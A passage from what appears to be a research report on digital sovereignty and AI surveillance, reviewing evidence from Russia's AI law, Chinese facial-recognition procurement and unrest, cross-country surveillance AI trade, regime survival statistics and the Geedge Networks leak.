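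Roberts also allows that authoritarian governments might claim legitimacy from output, but admits that output is hard to measure and easy to manipulate. This is too generous for a study of entrenchment, because a ruler could provide excellent hospitals and still be impossible to remove. The relevant part of Roberts's test is input, especially whether citizens can withdraw their consent.

Other writers defend sovereignty as a protection for the weak. SDG Action's *Digital sovereignty can further human rights* cites the European Court of Justice, which struck down data transfers to the United States because American agencies could spy on Europeans without adequate safeguards or redress. It also describes Māori communities in New Zealand who claim authority over their own health data. First Nations in Canada have made similar claims against the federal government since 1998. The article proposes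 distinguishing claims to sovereignty that challenge a dominant power from those that strengthen one, and places China's Great Firewall in the second group.

A government may have little power over Google but a great deal over a local newspaper. A law that forces Google to store data in the country can correct the government's weakness with Google while also giving it more power over the newspaper.

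### Sovereignty as a service

Companies now also market sovereignty as something customers can buy. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025), in *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, studied the websites, blog posts and product descriptions with which the three largest cloud companies, all American, launched sovereignty programmes in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft offered governments a "Cloud for Sovereignty". Amazon made a "Digital Sovereignty Pledge" and defined sovereignty as "having control over digital assets". Google produced a tool that assesses a customer's needs and recommends services from Google Cloud.

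Such products leave the seller with considerable control. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that a company that provides software by subscription can update it remotely or turn it off. According to Lawfare, critics call selling these products "sovereignty washing" because the CLOUD Act and American surveillance law still bind the seller.

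Official language is harder to interpret because companies now sell products labelled "sovereign". A ministry that announces a sovereign cloud may be repeating its supplier's marketing, so the phrase is poor evidence that the ministry has become independent or that it plans to watch anyone. Brazil's government, for instance, promotes digital sovereignty and has bought "sovereign" cloud services from Amazon.

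It also distinguishes between independence from other countries and power over citizens, which are both called "sovereignty". A government that rents computing from an American company gains little independence from the United States, but it can still use the computers to search its citizens' records. The supplier is then one more party that could refuse to cooperate with a power grab, although it would lose a customer by refusing. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa did not analyse what governments bought or did with the services, so their work doesn't show how often a supplier has acted as a check.

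### Signs in the text

Securitisation theory describes how governments turn an ordinary issue into a security emergency. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, set out three steps: the government declares that something is under threat, demands extraordinary measures to protect it, and justifies breaking established rules. They found that Russia's AI strategy presents AI as a tool for spreading "prohibited information", and that the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the communications regulator influence AI policy beyond their basic responsibilities.

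With this theory, a researcher can identify an emergency but not its target, since a government could also declare one over foreign-made network equipment. Looking at whom the rules bind and who can challenge them helps identify the target.

| Part of the text | Points to foreign suppliers | Points to domestic critics |
|---|---|---|
| New duties | Fall on vendors and cloud companies | Fall on users, journalists and associations |
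| The threat | A specific dependence, such as one supplier of chips | Harmful content, offended values or an undefined danger |
| "Foreign" | Describes who owns or legally controls a company | Describes a citizen's funding, contacts or opinions |
| The state's own access to data | Needs approval from a court | Is exempt from the law's limits |
| Appeals | Citizens can sue, and can sue the state too | An agency decides, often in secret |

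"Foreign agent" clauses are among the clearest signs of a domestic target. Russia's 2012 law required politically active organisations to register as foreign agents if they received money from abroad. Since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply the label to anyone they consider "under foreign influence", even if that person receives no foreign money. Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office also investigated domestic organisations over foreign funding. The name alone is not a reliable sign, because the United States has had a Foreign Agents Registration Act since 1938, but the American law requires some evidence that a person acts at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal.

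An exemption for security services is not by itself a sign of repression, since the European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used only for national security. It is more worrying when no court reviews what the services do, and when the same law gives them access to more data. Pohle and Thiel note that governments usually justify storing data within the country as a defence against foreign spies and companies. Observers often suspect that governments also want to give their own police easier access to the data, but governments rarely say so.

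A reassuring text can also mislead. On paper, Russian technology companies give the security services access to users' data only if a court authorises it. Ignatov and Kerimi cite frequent reports in independent media that companies such as VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, have given the services access after just a telephone call.

By these signs, Russia's AI law has more than one target. Its ownership and hosting rules are aimed at foreign suppliers. The government may also require state information systems to use only domestic models. Many countries would regard that as ordinary caution, but the power extends to other "sensitive sectors". The values clause, by contrast, governs what answers Russian citizens may get from Russian models. The procedure gives mixed signals too. The lower house passed the bill in two days, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law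 regulating AI* (2026), but a broader draft had gone through public consultation that spring.

The requirements for sovereign and national models do not take effect until March 2027, and existing systems that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major models build on foreign ones. The statute is good evidence of how the Russian government justifies control over AI, but there is no enforcement of the values clause to study yet.

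## Statistics from within one country: facial recognition and unrest in China

Russia's AI law is too new for anyone to measure its effects, but Chinese police have been buying facial recognition for more than a decade, and China's finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Researchers can therefore compare parts of China where police bought a lot with parts where they bought little. The same party rules all of these places, so differences between regimes can't explain differences in unrest. For the same reason, the comparison can't show directly whether the technology keeps that party in power.

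The most detailed study of this kind is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They tested for a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, the purchases reduce later unrest, and the contracts help Chinese companies develop better software.

The record of unrest comes from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It includes 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were "demands", such as calls for policy change, and "threats", such as threats to boycott.

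The data on purchases come from a search of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Some of the other contracts may have been for products other than facial recognition, because the companies include hardware makers such as Hikvision.

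### Unrest, then purchases

Beraja and colleagues compared 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, or about 0.7 of a contract. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies, and for police contracts it is about 3.5 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and fell back afterwards, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

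Something else could still have caused both the protests and the purchases of facial recognition, such as a factory closure that angered workers and also worried the police. Weather can help rule this out. Suppose anger over unpaid wages is spreading across China and two similar cities are close to a protest. A thunderstorm keeps people home in one city, while the other stays dry and has a protest. If police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason, because only chance determined which city had one. Economists call weather used in this way an instrumental variable.

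Beraja and colleagues started with 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then looked only at the unrest that these combinations predicted. An increase of one standard deviation in this predicted unrest led to an increase of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations in procurement, nearly double the first estimate.

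The larger figure is probably too high. The procedure divides the data at random, and the published figures all come from a single division. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the 0.20 they had found without using weather.

The method also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through its effect on unrest. A flood might break this assumption by destroying equipment that the police then replace. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 potential violations of this kind. He found that plausible side effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results. Beraja and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict police purchases. If storms led to purchases by some other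 route, weather alone should have predicted them. But weather alone did not predict unrest very well either, so the method works only if weather influences which places join a wider wave of protest.

The timing of the purchases also supports this part of the argument, so it doesn't depend entirely on the weather. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks. We would expect this if AI were replacing some of the people a ruler depends on.

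### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

The effect of facial recognition on unrest is harder to establish, because police buy the most of the technology where there is the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effect directly, so they asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures where police had already accumulated AI.

Police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest. With an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where police had accumulated both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

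The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The estimated cut is in how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not in the overall amount of unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and one standard deviation more AI and cameras combined was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more. There may be a real reduction that these figures don't show, because police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble. But the study is better evidence that facial recognition prevents some surges of unrest than that it reduces a prefecture's overall unrest.

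To test whether prefectures that buy a lot of AI are simply better governed, the researchers looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks. They found no similar effect on unrest. Past unrest and police hiring did not explain the result either. But police forces that bought facial recognition might also have recruited more informers at the same time, which would not appear in the contracts.

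Measuring unrest from news reports creates another problem. If the police forces with the best technology are also the best at keeping protests out of the news, their prefectures will look calmer than they are. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are. Their argument is reasonable for 2014 to 2020, but the problem may be worse now, at least on social media. Freedom House (2026) checked 2,970 protest-related posts from the second half of 2025 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that two-thirds had disappeared.

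Beraja told MIT News that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes, 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*). The four economists are more cautious in a footnote to the paper, where they write that they do not believe China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least not yet. They claim only that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce. The Communist Party had already ruled for more than 60 years before the first purchase in their data.

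### What the companies gained

In the last part of the cycle, a company that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of about 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest gained less, so the benefit did not come only from having a government customer. Police contracts can give a company access to large amounts of data for training its software.

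These companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. That result depends on very few cases, because only about 1 percent of the companies with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The software figures are more reliable, although they show only the number of products, not their quality.

The same facial recognition contract can strengthen a domestic AI industry and help the police watch protesters. A government that claims technological sovereignty could sincerely want both, so we could not infer from its sincerity about industrial policy whether it also meant to control its critics.

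### Who pays for better surveillance

Chinese police had digital surveillance long before they had facial recognition. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police system the government began funding in 2001. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list for petitioning the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras.

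Xu's theory begins with the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, and welfare and public services are an efficient way to do that. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more political arrests and less public spending.

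The Golden Shield reached different counties at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts in their counties then grew by about 4 to 12 percent more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. Spending on welfare and agriculture rose more slowly in these counties, while education spending showed no clear difference.

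To measure arrests, Xu used a list of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission, with 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Counties that piloted the second-phase cameras had about 0.1 more political detentions a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in the pilot counties.

The first-phase results are weaker evidence than the camera pilots. Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave for excellent work on the project, and police departments keen enough to win them might have increased their spending anyway. The ministry spread the camera pilots fairly evenly across the provinces as demonstrations, and a county's earlier political arrests did not predict whether it would get a pilot.

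By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the activists, or that activists may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which. The system succeeded if the police had run out of activists to arrest, but its effect lasted only a few years if activists had learned to avoid it.

Most of this surveillance did not involve AI, so Xu's study is evidence about digital repression more broadly. It fits two predictions from the theories of entrenchment: that better technology brings more preventive repression, and that a ruler who needs less public support spends less on public services. But security spending rose, so the study doesn't suggest that the ruler needed fewer police. Beraja and colleagues found a later fall in police hiring, which may mean that facial recognition saves labour even though databases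 and ordinary cameras did not. This is only a guess, because the two studies measure different things.

### Newer evidence from China

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the finding that cameras need software to have much effect. It combines records of 136,330 protests with 8.2 million street photographs, in which software counted the cameras. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, though some protests may have moved a few streets away.

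This analysis covers a much larger collection of protests than *AI-tocracy* and gives a similar picture, which lends some support to that paper's findings. However, it is not an exact replication, and the association it shows might have other causes. If people were mainly afraid of being seen, cameras alone should have reduced the total number of protests. Facial recognition probably matters more because it lets police find the organisers before a protest grows.

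Police still have to stop those organisers, and officials may not bother. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, examined 51,611 contracts to see how Chinese cities deal with this problem, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Many cities employ grid workers, who each watch over a small group of households and settle disputes. The cities now track these workers by GPS and require them to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that introduced this monitoring.

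Theories of AI-enabled coups focus on machines that replace people who might refuse orders. Zhang's findings suggest a cheaper method, already in use, of keeping people in their jobs but tracking them so that they can no longer quietly neglect their work. This method is of limited use in a power grab, because a system that can detect a skipped patrol still can't make a thousand officers fire on a crowd.

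Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but the effect fades as they reassess the risk of disobeying. That would fit one of Xu's explanations for 2017, although everyday obedience is quite different from political protest.

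Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. For the second quarter of 2026, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846, down from 1,363 in the last quarter of 2025 and slightly below the quarterly average for 2024. Hundreds of protests a quarter suggest that surveillance has not made protest impossible, but they don't refute *AI-tocracy*, since there might have been more without surveillance. Much of the unrest has economic causes. Protests over unpaid wages have risen before every Lunar New Year since 2023 and reached a new peak before the 2026 holiday, so part of the later fall may be seasonal. Homeowners, many of them in disputes with developers, accounted for 36 percent of events in the second quarter of 2026. Police may tolerate a crowd demanding wages from a bankrupt builder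 but use cameras to track anyone who tries to unite such crowds into a movement.

The technology has also changed since 2020, when the data in *AI-tocracy* end. The latest "city brains" came later, and the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* describes them as more sophisticated than facial-recognition cameras. Their effects could be larger, but we can't measure them with Beraja's or Xu's data.

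### Would it work elsewhere?

Beraja and colleagues suggest that Russia, which also makes advanced facial recognition, might develop a similar cycle, and that other autocracies might import Chinese systems for political control. They present both as questions for further research. An importer's police could get some of the benefit, but its domestic AI industry would get much less, because the revenue would go abroad and the data might too.

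The effect on unrest may not transfer in full either. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei expects authoritarian governments that buy Chinese equipment to improve their surveillance substantially. But he argues that the equipment alone will not give them China's capabilities, which also depend on the Communist Party's Leninist organisation. The Chinese findings support his argument. Facial recognition worked best where police had already installed many cameras, and grid workers were there to act on what the police learned. A government with a few hundred cameras in its capital and an unreliable police force lacks both the camera coverage and the dependable staff.

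The little direct evidence from importing countries points to a weaker effect than in China. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, found only limited support for the claim that Chinese surveillance exports reduce unrest, and some sign that protests may increase in the short term. The purchases may not cause that increase, since governments may buy the equipment because they already expect unrest. It seems most reasonable to expect a smaller effect there, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

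Many counterweight states also differ from China in how an incumbent can lose power. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, so protest is one of the few ways they can pressure it. In a country with competitive elections, an incumbent could suppress every protest and still lose the next vote. Facial recognition would help that incumbent stay in power only if it also affected the election, for instance by helping police intimidate opposition organisers. Researchers cannot test this with the Chinese data because China has no competitive national elections.

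## Statistics across countries: who buys surveillance AI and what follows

Evidence on whether surveillance helps incumbents survive competitive elections has to come from outside China. Researchers have compared countries' imports of surveillance AI, digital repression and internet laws. These comparisons cover many more kinds of government than the Chinese studies, but their data are cruder, mostly company announcements and experts' ratings.

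### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, who studied Chinese police contracts, have also studied international sales. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* compiles 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which a company sold surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, to a customer abroad. The deals involve 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215.

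The list began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Only 313 of these described a real deal, so the researchers searched company websites and news reports for more. They counted a camera network for a whole city as one deal, and did the same for the security system that the German company Bosch supplied for a single bridge in China. Prices are known for only about 5 percent of deals. Some buyers were private companies, although these often resell to governments.

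China exports a lot of almost everything, so a long list of Chinese deals would not by itself show a particular strength in surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, in fields such as robotics and genomics. They estimated that China has a relative advantage of 47 percentage points in surveillance AI. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a typical exporter sells robots to 40 countries out of 100 and surveillance AI to five, while China sells robots to 40 and surveillance AI to 52. The typical exporter reaches 35 fewer countries with surveillance AI than with robots, and China reaches 12 more, which gives China an advantage of 47 points.

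They also report in the abstract that "autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI". But strong democracies buy more of it. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

| Deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese suppliers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American suppliers | 2.4 | 0.8 |
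| "Smart city" systems, all suppliers | 14.7 | 6.4 |

At the same level of wealth, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import a given advanced good from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about half a point. So they buy surveillance AI about as widely as strong democracies of similar wealth, but buy other advanced goods less widely.

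They also favour Chinese suppliers, which accounted for about a quarter of their deals but less than a tenth of strong democracies' deals. Chinese aid does not explain this, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy. Restrictions on such sales by IBM, Microsoft and Google don't explain it either, because the first dates from 2018 and the pattern is older.

Still, companies from many countries other than China made about three-quarters of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies. German companies made 124 smart-city deals worldwide, second only to Chinese companies, which made 158. A threat model that considered only Chinese exports would miss most of the trade. A government that wants to avoid both China and the United States can buy surveillance AI in Europe.

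### Purchases after unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls used. The researchers found no similar rise in the years before or after, or in strong democracies. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the data are annual, so it is unclear whether the unrest or the purchase came first.

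Many of the buyers also began to hold worse elections. Beraja and colleagues compared 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s, using an index of election quality that covers, for example, whether opposition leaders could run and whether foreign monitors were present. Countries that bought one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest fell by about 0.56 more on the index, which is large given that the standard deviation across such countries is 0.6.

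But the purchases may not have caused the decline. A president who decides, after a wave of protests, never to risk a fair election again might order cameras, buy weapons, bar his main rival from running and send the election monitors home. His country would show a purchase after unrest and then a decline in its elections, even if the cameras never worked. Beraja and colleagues accept that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater control. They also found that imports of Chinese weapons rose with unrest while Chinese investment in construction did not, which is consistent with a government preparing for a crackdown.

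Buying American surveillance AI was associated with a similar fall of 0.67, although that estimate is much less precise. A smaller fall would be expected if Chinese technology in particular were doing the damage. When the test was repeated with only smart-city deals, where the buyer is explicitly a government, the fall shrank to 0.21, with a margin of error more than twice as large.

The study's most direct evidence on entrenchment is a comparison of 44 countries. Of the 21 that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The comparison also counts only transitions to democracy, so it does not distinguish an autocrat who stayed in office from one overthrown by another autocrat.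 Beraja and colleagues warned in an earlier abstract that this trade could "beget more autocracies abroad". It may have that effect, but six transitions are too few to show it.

### What governments do with the equipment

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, came closer to measuring an effect. They studied 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate how digital repression would have developed without the project. In autocracies, surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the targeting of people for what they wrote online all rose above that estimate. In democracies none did, which Carter and Carter attribute to courts, legislatures, independent media and an active civil society.

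The method deals well with lasting differences between countries, but less well with a government that decided to crack down in the same year it signed the contract. It helps that Carter and Carter found no similar rise in repression when countries expanded their digital infrastructure in general, including internet access.

Most of this repression does not need AI. Huawei's networks generally include equipment for deep packet inspection. Researchers have found this equipment in 72 countries and linked it to censorship in at least 18 of them. Market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid predicted which countries received Huawei projects, but regime type did not. Autocrats may therefore buy a network for the same reasons as other governments and learn later that it can also be used for repression.

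This is fairly good evidence that governments use imported technology against their critics. It does not show that the technology keeps them in power, because a government may target its repression more precisely when it is in more danger.

### Do these rulers last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) directly tests whether digital repression is linked to regime survival. Its index combines experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled alternatives to popular platforms. The paper compares this index with whether autocratic regimes survived from 2001 to 2017, a period in which 41 collapsed.

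Frantz and colleagues matched each year's events with the previous year's expert rating, because a rating from the same year can reflect the events themselves. Experts who rated Tunisia for 2011 knew that protesters had driven out President Ben Ali that January and that censorship had then eased. Matching that rating with the events of 2011 would make Tunisia look like a regime that fell because it repressed too little.

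They found that digital repression reduces protest. A one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of at least one anti-government protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. This estimate comes from changes within each regime over time, so lasting differences between, say, Cuba and Kenya cannot explain it.

The results on survival are much weaker. Regimes that scored one unit higher had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 3.7 percent. If that were a real effect, it would raise a regime's chance of lasting ten years from about 69 to 78 percent. But the result was not statistically significant under two more conventional methods. In a test of whether regimes became safer after increasing their digital repression, the effect was close to zero.

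One explanation for the difference is that regimes with loyal armies and well-organised parties last longer and also repress more online. Digital repression would then seem, when regimes are compared with one another, to cause survival that was due to the army and party. Another explanation is that rulers increase digital repression when they feel threatened, which would hide a real benefit in the comparison over time. The data include only 41 collapses, too few to determine which explanation is right.

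A reduction in protest may also be too small to have a detectable effect on regime survival. Protests brought down 23 percent of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017. If digital repression prevents about 9 percent of protest years, as the estimate implies, and those protests are as dangerous as the rest, the yearly risk of collapse would fall only from 3.7 to about 3.6 percent. No study of 41 collapses could detect that change. The risk would fall further if censors mainly stopped the protests most likely to topple a government.

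Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings rose along with digital repression. They suggest that police use surveillance to identify whom to hurt. The finding complicates the prediction from Dragu and Lupu's model that violence could become rarer because there would be fewer protests to suppress.

These figures measure whether regimes survive, and a regime can outlive its leader. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, point out that most authoritarian leaders lose power to insiders, for example in coups, while most research on digital repression concerns the public. If generals replace a president and govern much as before, the regime may still count as surviving in the data. Surveillance of ministers and officers could therefore matter a great deal to a president without appearing in statistics on protests or regime collapse.

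### Laws on data and the internet

The studies above cover technology and repression regardless of the reasons governments gave for them. Research on laws is more relevant to claims of sovereignty. *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?* (Su 2025) found that non-democratic governments adopted restrictive internet laws sooner when they faced street protests and already had the capacity to regulate the internet. Many used the Covid-19 pandemic as an opportunity to adopt them. The timing suggests that fear of domestic opponents was part of the motive. However, the study also includes laws that do not invoke sovereignty, and it does not show whether the laws help governments stay in power.

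A common economic argument for data sovereignty is that keeping data at home will bring investment in data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this with records of data-centre openings in 158 countries. In most countries, restricting transfers of personal data abroad had no effect on openings. The exceptions were mainly what they call downstream economies, where openings rose by about a third after governments adopted rules as strict as the European Union's. A government that passes such a law and gets no data centres may have been mistaken about economics, so the result does not show a hidden motive.

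Freedom House argued in 2020 that data-localisation laws, which require companies to store data within the country, had contributed to a decline in internet freedom. This is plausible, because police can more easily demand data from a server in their own country. But if the people who score internet freedom count such a law as a restriction, the score will fall when the law passes, even if the police never use it. Testing the argument would require a separate measure of what the police did.

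### What the freedom indices measure

People often cite annual freedom indices as evidence of digital authoritarianism. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* scores each country's internet freedom out of 100, based on 21 questions. In the 2026 edition, which covers June 2025 to May 2026, Vesteinsson reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. Freedom House paused coverage of another 34 countries that year and chose the remaining 38 to represent a range of regions and regimes, not at random, so we cannot assume that internet freedom fell in the same share of countries worldwide or compare the count directly with earlier editions.

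Freedom House's older survey, *Freedom in the World*, covers political rights and civil liberties in general. It has 25 main questions worth up to four points each. The organisation reports that global freedom has been declining for two decades.

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate hundreds of features of each country's politics, then uses a statistical model to combine their ratings. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the checks that courts and parliaments place on the executive. At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic.

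The size of the decline depends on how V-Dem averages the scores. If every country counts equally, the average has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, largely because India and other populous countries have become less democratic. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for all past years in each annual edition, so researchers should take all their scores from the same edition.

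None of these indices measures AI separately. Two of the larger declines in *Freedom on the Net 2026* were in Jordan, where the government cracked down on online discussion of regional conflicts, and Nigeria, where internet disruptions lasted for months in parts of Zamfara State. Neither the crackdown nor the disruptions required AI. A country's score could also rise because its government stopped blocking websites, even as one of its cities installed thousands of facial-recognition cameras.

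Country scores also don't account for whether a government justifies a measure by claiming sovereignty. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president required all international internet traffic to pass through one state-run company, which makes surveillance and censorship much easier. That measure can affect the country's score, but the effect would be the same if the president had justified it as child protection or counterterrorism.

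The indices are useful for describing the political conditions in which a government acquires surveillance AI. Using them to measure the technology's effects is riskier, because arrests of journalists may lower a score whether police found the journalists with software or through an informer.

### The missing dataset

*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) is the most promising starting point. Its data cover 2005 to 2024, ending seven years later than Frantz and colleagues' data, and separate what governments do from what they can do. Researchers could use that distinction to help test whether governments that can block particular services lose power less often. *Digital Authoritarianism* (Lucaccini, 2025) uses the index to show that closed regimes rely mainly on surveillance, online manipulation and shutdowns. But an overall score for digital repression cannot show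 how much of that repression depended on AI.

A better dataset would record when officials switched on each AI system, how many people it covered, and which agency ran it. It would list wiretaps, website blocking and shutdowns separately. It would also record the official justification for each system, so that researchers could compare purchases made in the name of sovereignty with similar purchases made in the name of fighting crime. Researchers would need court files or leaked records to show whether police used a system against opponents. The dataset would include incumbents who lost power and those who never bought surveillance AI, and would record how and when each incumbent left office.

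Even complete records would not show whether surveillance AI caused what followed. To test that, researchers need governments that wanted the technology but failed to get it for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Sanctions on a supplier or a company's decision to stop selling to police could provide such cases. If two similar governments ordered the same system and only one received it, comparing what followed in each would give much better evidence than any comparison between buyers and non-buyers.

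Autocracies are also too few, and collapse too rarely, for researchers to learn quickly whether surveillance AI helps them survive. Suppose it lowers an autocracy's yearly risk of collapse from 3.7 to 2.4 percent, the difference that Frantz and colleagues estimated for digital repression. A simple comparison would need about 5,500 regime-years of data (one regime observed for one year is one regime-year), split equally between users and non-users, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. The world's 92 autocracies would take 60 years to produce that much data. If the technology halved the risk, producing enough data would still take 27 years.

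Researchers can't wait that long, so they will have to study events that are more common than the fall of a regime, such as opposition gains in elections, protests that last more than a few days, court rulings against the executive, and resignations by ministers. Mayors and provincial governors could also provide cases, since they far outnumber presidents and some control their own police.

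## Leaked files and device forensics: what was installed and against whom

Cross-country data can show that a government bought surveillance equipment, but not whose phone the police searched. To learn that, investigators need evidence about particular devices and people, and they have four main ways of getting it.

The most direct way to find out what was installed on a phone is to examine it. Phones log when they start up, when a cable is plugged in and which apps are installed. If the police had the phone at the time, the logs can show almost minute by minute what they did, but they don't always show which agency was responsible. Spyware is also designed to hide, so finding none doesn't rule out an attack.

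Leaked company files show what a vendor built and for which customers. But the vendor may exaggerate in sales documents, a pilot may never become a working system, and a forger could insert false pages among real ones.

Contracts, customs records and freedom-of-information requests can establish who supplied what and when. They rarely show what the buyer did with it.

In network measurement, researchers scan the internet for servers set up like known spyware servers, or test which websites load from inside a country. This can show that a system is running, but seldom whom it watches, and a blocked page can look the same whichever company's equipment blocked it. Because the four methods fail in different ways, a finding is much stronger when two of them support it.

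### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells governments equipment resembling the Great Firewall, China's national system for filtering the internet. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that the company started in 2018 with Fang Binxing, the "Father of the Great Firewall", as its chief scientist. Many of its engineers came from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

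In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from the company and the laboratory became public. According to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025), InterSecLab, a digital security research group, had learned of the files around December 2024 and spent the months before their release checking them with other organisations. InterSecLab found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. Geedge was also building similar systems in China, including in Xinjiang.

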